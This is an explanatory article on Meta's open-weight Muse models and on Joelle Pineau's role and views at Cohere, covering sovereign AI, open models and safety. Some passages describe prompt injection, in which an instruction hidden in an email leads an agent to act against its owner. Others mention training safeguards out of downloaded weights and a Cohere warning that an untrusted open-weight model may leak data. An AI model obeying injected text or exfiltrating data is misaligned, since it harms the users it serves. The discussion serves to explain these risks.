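Meta returned to open models in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. Its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. Commercial pressure may explain both Meta's retreat from open models and its return. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed out that running AI had become more expensive and that companies wanted control of the models they used.

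The larger release, Muse Spark Open, came on October 15, 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. The model uses only about 5% of its parameters to produce each token, or piece of text, so it runs much faster than its full size suggests. A computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory. Meta's solution for home users is to link two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a combined terabyte of memory.

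| Model | Released | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Through Meta's products, with a preview for selected developers |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | Closed | Through Meta's paid services |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | Open | Muse Model License |

The Muse Model License is less permissive than Apache 2.0. Meta says that its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Chen (2026) mentions the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta still keeps its best models closed and sells its strongest one. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Muse Spark Open was only the second open model in the Muse family and was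 weaker than Muse Wonder, released three days earlier.

In his reported remarks on open models, Wang mostly promised that they would come. Zuckerberg and Wang's division give the fullest reasons for them. In its launch post, the division says that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home," and that open models help safety research across the field. Zuckerberg also wants the United States to lead in open models. He believes foreign labs have several advantages in this area, partly because American labs face more restrictions on training data. He opposes banning foreign open models and defends distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another.

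Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open AI is important because people need shared tools to protect themselves against AI-assisted hacking. But he told Fortune (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta-designed AI systems. The license gives his suspicion some basis, though a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the public.

Open release is also hard to reconcile with Wang's earlier concern about keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Meta can fix or withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall downloaded weights, and anyone who has them can try to train the safeguards away. This matters more because the first Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk level in chemistry and biology before Meta added protections. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, and that the model met the release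 thresholds of its newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

On the day it released Muse Spark Open for anyone to download, Meta published a model card with detailed results, but said that the full evaluation report would be "available soon." Under the earlier framework, moving a model from a closed to an open release was a specific reason to update its safety report promptly.

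## Joelle Pineau at Cohere: her work and her views

### From McGill to FAIR

Pineau studied engineering at the University of Waterloo, earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon and became a professor at McGill University in Montreal, a post she has kept while working in industry. In September 2017 she joined Facebook, now Meta, to lead a new FAIR lab in Montreal, and she later led all of FAIR. She told the podcast Pioneers of AI in early 2026 that the team grew from perhaps 100 people to about 600 while she led it.

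Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* that FAIR helped develop the first generation of Llama models. Pineau was not an author of the first Llama paper, so she contributed as a research manager. Cohere gave her more credit, calling her an "LLM pioneer" in its funding announcement, *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation to accelerate enterprise efficiency*, which appears on the site of PSP Investments, an investor.

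Pineau's most lasting influence on other researchers may come from her Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which authors use to report whether they have disclosed enough for someone else to repeat their work. Training a model involves chance, so the same program can score well on one run and badly on the next, and an author who reports only the best run can make a weak method look strong. Under the checklist, authors should describe the algorithm and its assumptions, prove any theorem in full, and say where the data came from, what they left out and how they divided it between training and testing. For experiments, they should report the settings they tried, how they chose among them, the number of runs, how much the results varied and what computers they used. They should also say whether they are sharing their code, with the exact commands that produce each result. NeurIPS, one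 of the field's main conferences, adopted the checklist in 2019. Authors could still answer no to an item, so the checklist revealed omissions but didn't require authors to fix them.

### Why Cohere created the post

Cohere announced Pineau's appointment as its first chief AI officer on August 14, 2025, along with new funding. OpenAI was then reportedly worth $300 billion, about 44 times as much as Cohere. At that size, Cohere couldn't outbid Meta for researchers, and hiring a respected leader is one of the cheaper ways to attract them. Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, which co-led the funding round, cited the hire as evidence that Cohere could "attract and retain the best."

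Retaining them was harder; three days earlier Sara Hooker, who ran the company's research arm, Cohere Labs, had announced that she was leaving. Pineau took over supervision of the lab and Marzieh Fadaee became its head, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. The new post therefore filled a gap in senior research leadership, whether or not Cohere had planned it.

Pineau told Hemmadi that she had other offers. She chose Cohere because it worked on interesting business uses of AI, developed the technology responsibly and was one of the few companies able to train large models. She also wanted to help build a Canadian company. She was not worried about losing the competition for researchers. In her view, world-class research takes a solid team rather than "a collection of stars."

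Accounts of Pineau's job agree about research but differ slightly about products. BetaKit describes her as directing both, while Hemmadi wrote that she would lead research and advise on new products. HumanX's 2026 speaker biography, *Joelle Pineau*, gives her "a key role" in product strategy, which is also less than directing it.

None of these descriptions includes policy. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote the company's main statement on AI regulation, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few large American labs writing them and deciding how fast the technology should progress. He compared this to US regulators' 1975 endorsement of credit-rating agencies, which later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. Gomez has an obvious interest in keeping larger competitors from setting the rules,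 but that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

### Models, agents and sovereign AI

Cohere's main product is North, a platform on which a company's employees can build AI agents and link them to automate routine work. Pineau compares Cohere's models to an engine and North to the vehicle around it. A client can install both on its own servers, so the agents can read internal files without any of that data reaching Cohere. This privacy matters to banks, hospitals and governments, which have legal duties to protect the data they hold. It also makes Cohere's research harder, because the company sees less of how people use its models. In August 2025, Pineau said one of the challenges of her job was keeping each client's data confidential while training better models for all of them.

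Pineau inherited North, which Cohere had made widely available the week before her appointment and had already sold in customized versions to the bank RBC and the telecom companies Bell and STC. She also inherited the approach behind Aya, a line of multilingual models that helped Cohere win business in Korea and Japan. By her account, Aya began with researchers who wanted more people to have access to language models, not with a request from the sales team.

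Command A+, which Cohere released in 2026, is easier to connect to Pineau. It is the company's largest model yet, a mixture of experts that divides processing among specialized sub-models, and Cohere says it runs twice as fast as its earlier models. TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026), part of the magazine's list of influential people in AI, credits her leadership for Cohere's open models, including this one. The credit is reasonable for someone who oversees research, but the article doesn't attribute any particular decision to her.

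Cohere sells all of this as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a government or company can run under its own control and its own country's law. Pineau told TIME in August 2026 that a provider of cloud-based models might raise its prices, suffer an outage or get caught in a dispute with a government, and then "a critical part of your infrastructure gets shut off." That June, the US government had forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. Days after the withdrawal, Pineau argued on the podcast AI Inside that companies should run models on their own terms. Nolan (2026) writes in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Gomez had been preparing for such a cutoff for years.

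A client that holds a copy of the model can keep running it whatever happens to Cohere's relations with Washington. But this sovereignty doesn't extend to hardware. Cohere built Command A+ with chips from Nvidia, an American company that has invested in Cohere, and a client needs similar chips to run large models. Running an older model at home is also a poor substitute if a competitor has access to a much better one abroad. Cohere's customers are buying protection against losing the model they have, and may have to accept a less capable one to get it.

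The largest deal is a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The two announced the plan in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement in September, subject to final regulatory approval. Cohere said the combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026), an AFP interview with Pineau published by The Star, reports that the Canadian and German governments backed the deal, which would create a company worth about $20 billion. In it, Pineau said some customers feared "getting locked out of US tech solutions" and that Cohere was happy to offer an alternative. She helped explain the strategy in public, but the announcements don't show what part she had in making the deal.

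Much of the other government work is at an early stage. In June 2026, Cohere signed a memorandum with Québec to explore uses of AI in the public service (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*). In July, it joined with Carahsoft, an IT contractor, to offer North to American state and federal agencies, so it is selling sovereignty to the United States as well as to customers who want protection from the United States.

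The Canadian government is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026). Cohere said in its release that the C$4 billion covers research and infrastructure in a program that had already begun in 2024 and runs through 2031.

Pineau's involvement is clearest in Cohere's scientific work. In May 2026 she spoke for the company when it agreed to work with Mila, the Montreal AI institute she belongs to, on how well models handle Québec French. She was still chief AI officer in September, when HumanX listed her under that title for a session on sovereign AI at its Amsterdam conference on the 23rd.

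### Superintelligence as a distraction

Cohere's founders have said repeatedly that they are not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Pineau took the same position when she joined. She told Hemmadi in August 2025 that researchers face similar problems whether or not they want to build superintelligence. They have to work out how to scale models up, train them by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) and extend them to more languages and media. She wanted to build models that do "productive, efficient work." She was blunter in May 2026, when she told AFP that Cohere doesn't spend much time talking about AGI, dismissed the theorizing as a distraction and quoted the company slogan, "ROI over AGI" (ROI is return on investment).

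This is a view about what a company should work on. Pineau did not say that superintelligence is impossible or far away. On Pioneers of AI, she casually described her field as "building general intelligence," by which she seems to have meant models that can do many kinds of tasks.

Her August argument can also be used against her position. If the same research leads to both useful business tools and superintelligence, a lab that ignores superintelligence may still help bring it about without preparing for it. Wang's November 2026 essay makes this more pressing, since he thinks models will soon be able to automate AI research. If he is right, the tools businesses want will also change quickly, and a company that aimed only to build useful models could find that its models are no longer good enough to sell. Pineau made her main remarks on the subject at least six months before that essay, so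 they don't address it.

On the podcast in early 2026, the host mentioned an MIT study in which 95% of organizations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. Pineau said she was seeing much more value than that, but that it was too early "to put a number on it." She thought the figure showed that companies had not yet found the right tasks for AI. That may well be true, but a company that measures itself by return on investment will eventually need to put a number on that value.

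Cohere and Meta both have a commercial interest in this debate. Cohere can't afford to compete in the race that Meta is running, so it benefits if customers think the race doesn't matter to them. Meta benefits if investors expect an enormous payoff. Pineau seemed aware of these incentives when AFP asked whether warnings of doom would bring Cohere more attention. She said they might get "a lot more air time" and joked about trying some "spicy takes."

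### Safety as an engineering problem

Pineau told AFP in May 2026 that some people had scared the public about AI instead of helping it understand "the real risks." She listed these as job disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security, all of which are problems that Cohere's customers already have.

She was most specific about agents. In early 2026 an open-source personal assistant called OpenClaw spread very quickly, and Pineau spent a weekend studying it. One danger she described is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an agent will read, such as an instruction hidden in an email, to make the agent act against its owner. She was even more interested in what happens when many agents interact. Developers usually build an agent as if nothing around it will change, but these agents had begun to negotiate and pass work to one another. She compared this to self-driving cars.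 People worried for years about whom a car should choose to hit, but one of the problems that proved hard in practice was a parking lot full of Waymo taxis blocking one another. She concluded that networks of agents will need something like social norms.

Pineau said a company can attack its own system as much as it likes before release, but it discovers the creative abuses only "when you go at scale." Cohere routinely uses older benchmarks to catch a model getting worse, harder ones to drive progress, and comparisons by human evaluators. For business tasks, the tester must first define what counts as finished and what counts as excellent. These tests mostly measure whether a model is useful, and would not necessarily reveal whether it could help someone build a weapon.

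The company's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, published in February 2025, six months before Pineau arrived, has a similar emphasis. It covers malicious use, such as writing malware, and harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code or a discriminatory decision. Cohere weighs how likely and how severe each harm would be in the customer's setting. That approach suits a bank choosing an AI system, but the framework gives much less attention than Meta's to abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe.

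Pineau has said very little about loss of control. In the AFP interview she criticized alarm about hypothetical scenarios without saying which ones she meant, and she gave no argument that people would stay in charge of much more capable systems. The AI Inside episode covered what stops an agent from taking an action it shouldn't, a small version of the same problem. Someone who worries about loss of control could accept everything she says about agents and add that failures will matter more as agents get better, because learning from mistakes after release works only when the mistakes are small enough to recover from.

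Gomez sounds more worried than Pineau about cyberattacks, at least. He wrote in September 2026 that they are getting cheaper faster than defenses are improving. Cohere has since announced a proposal to buy AISLE, a security company, and has hired Jaya Baloo as its first chief information security officer.

### Open models, at Meta and at Cohere

Pineau defended openness in AI research long before she joined Cohere. While at Meta, she appeared on episode 908 of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI* to discuss why its benefits outweigh its risks. In early 2026 she told Pioneers of AI that she favors releasing models "early and often" for safety, because researchers then find flaws sooner, while there is still time to fix them. She also thinks outside scrutiny raises the standard of a lab's own work, and said Cohere's record on openness helped draw her there.

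She uses "open source" strictly, to mean sharing everything another researcher needs to reproduce a result, including the code and data that open-weight releases often leave out. By this standard, much of what companies call open source is not, including Cohere's own launch of Command A+. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* mentions weights and guides to using them, but no training data. The model would fall well short of her checklist, which asks for much more than the finished model.

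Cohere's terms for using its models have loosened since Pineau joined. When the host of Pioneers of AI said that the company opened some models for research but kept commercial use proprietary, Pineau did not correct her. Developers can now use and modify Command A+ for free. The change has a business reason, as Nick Frosst, another co-founder, expects free models to bring in customers for the other things Cohere sells (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth*). Meta, by contrast, opens some models but keeps its best ones closed.

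In July 2026 Cohere signed a public letter defending open-weight models, along with OpenAI, Google and most other large AI companies. Anthropic was the main exception, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that such models widen access and strengthen competition, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

Finding a flaw in an open model doesn't mean the developer can fix it, which is a problem for Pineau's safety argument. A developer can patch a program like OpenClaw, but not model weights that strangers have already downloaded. Her argument is strongest for models that could do only limited harm, probably including most of Cohere's releases so far, and it weakens as models become more capable. She has not said publicly at what point, if any, she would keep a model closed.

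Open-weight models can also put their users at risk. In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Cohere warned that an untrusted model may leak data even when a company runs it on its own servers, presumably because an agent with internet access can send information out. Pineau had told AFP, in comments about Chinese models, that any developer in any country could arrange for a model to write malicious code, so customers should take the same precautions with all models. That advice applies to Cohere's models too, and customers can follow it more thoroughly when a company publishes its training data and code along with the weights.
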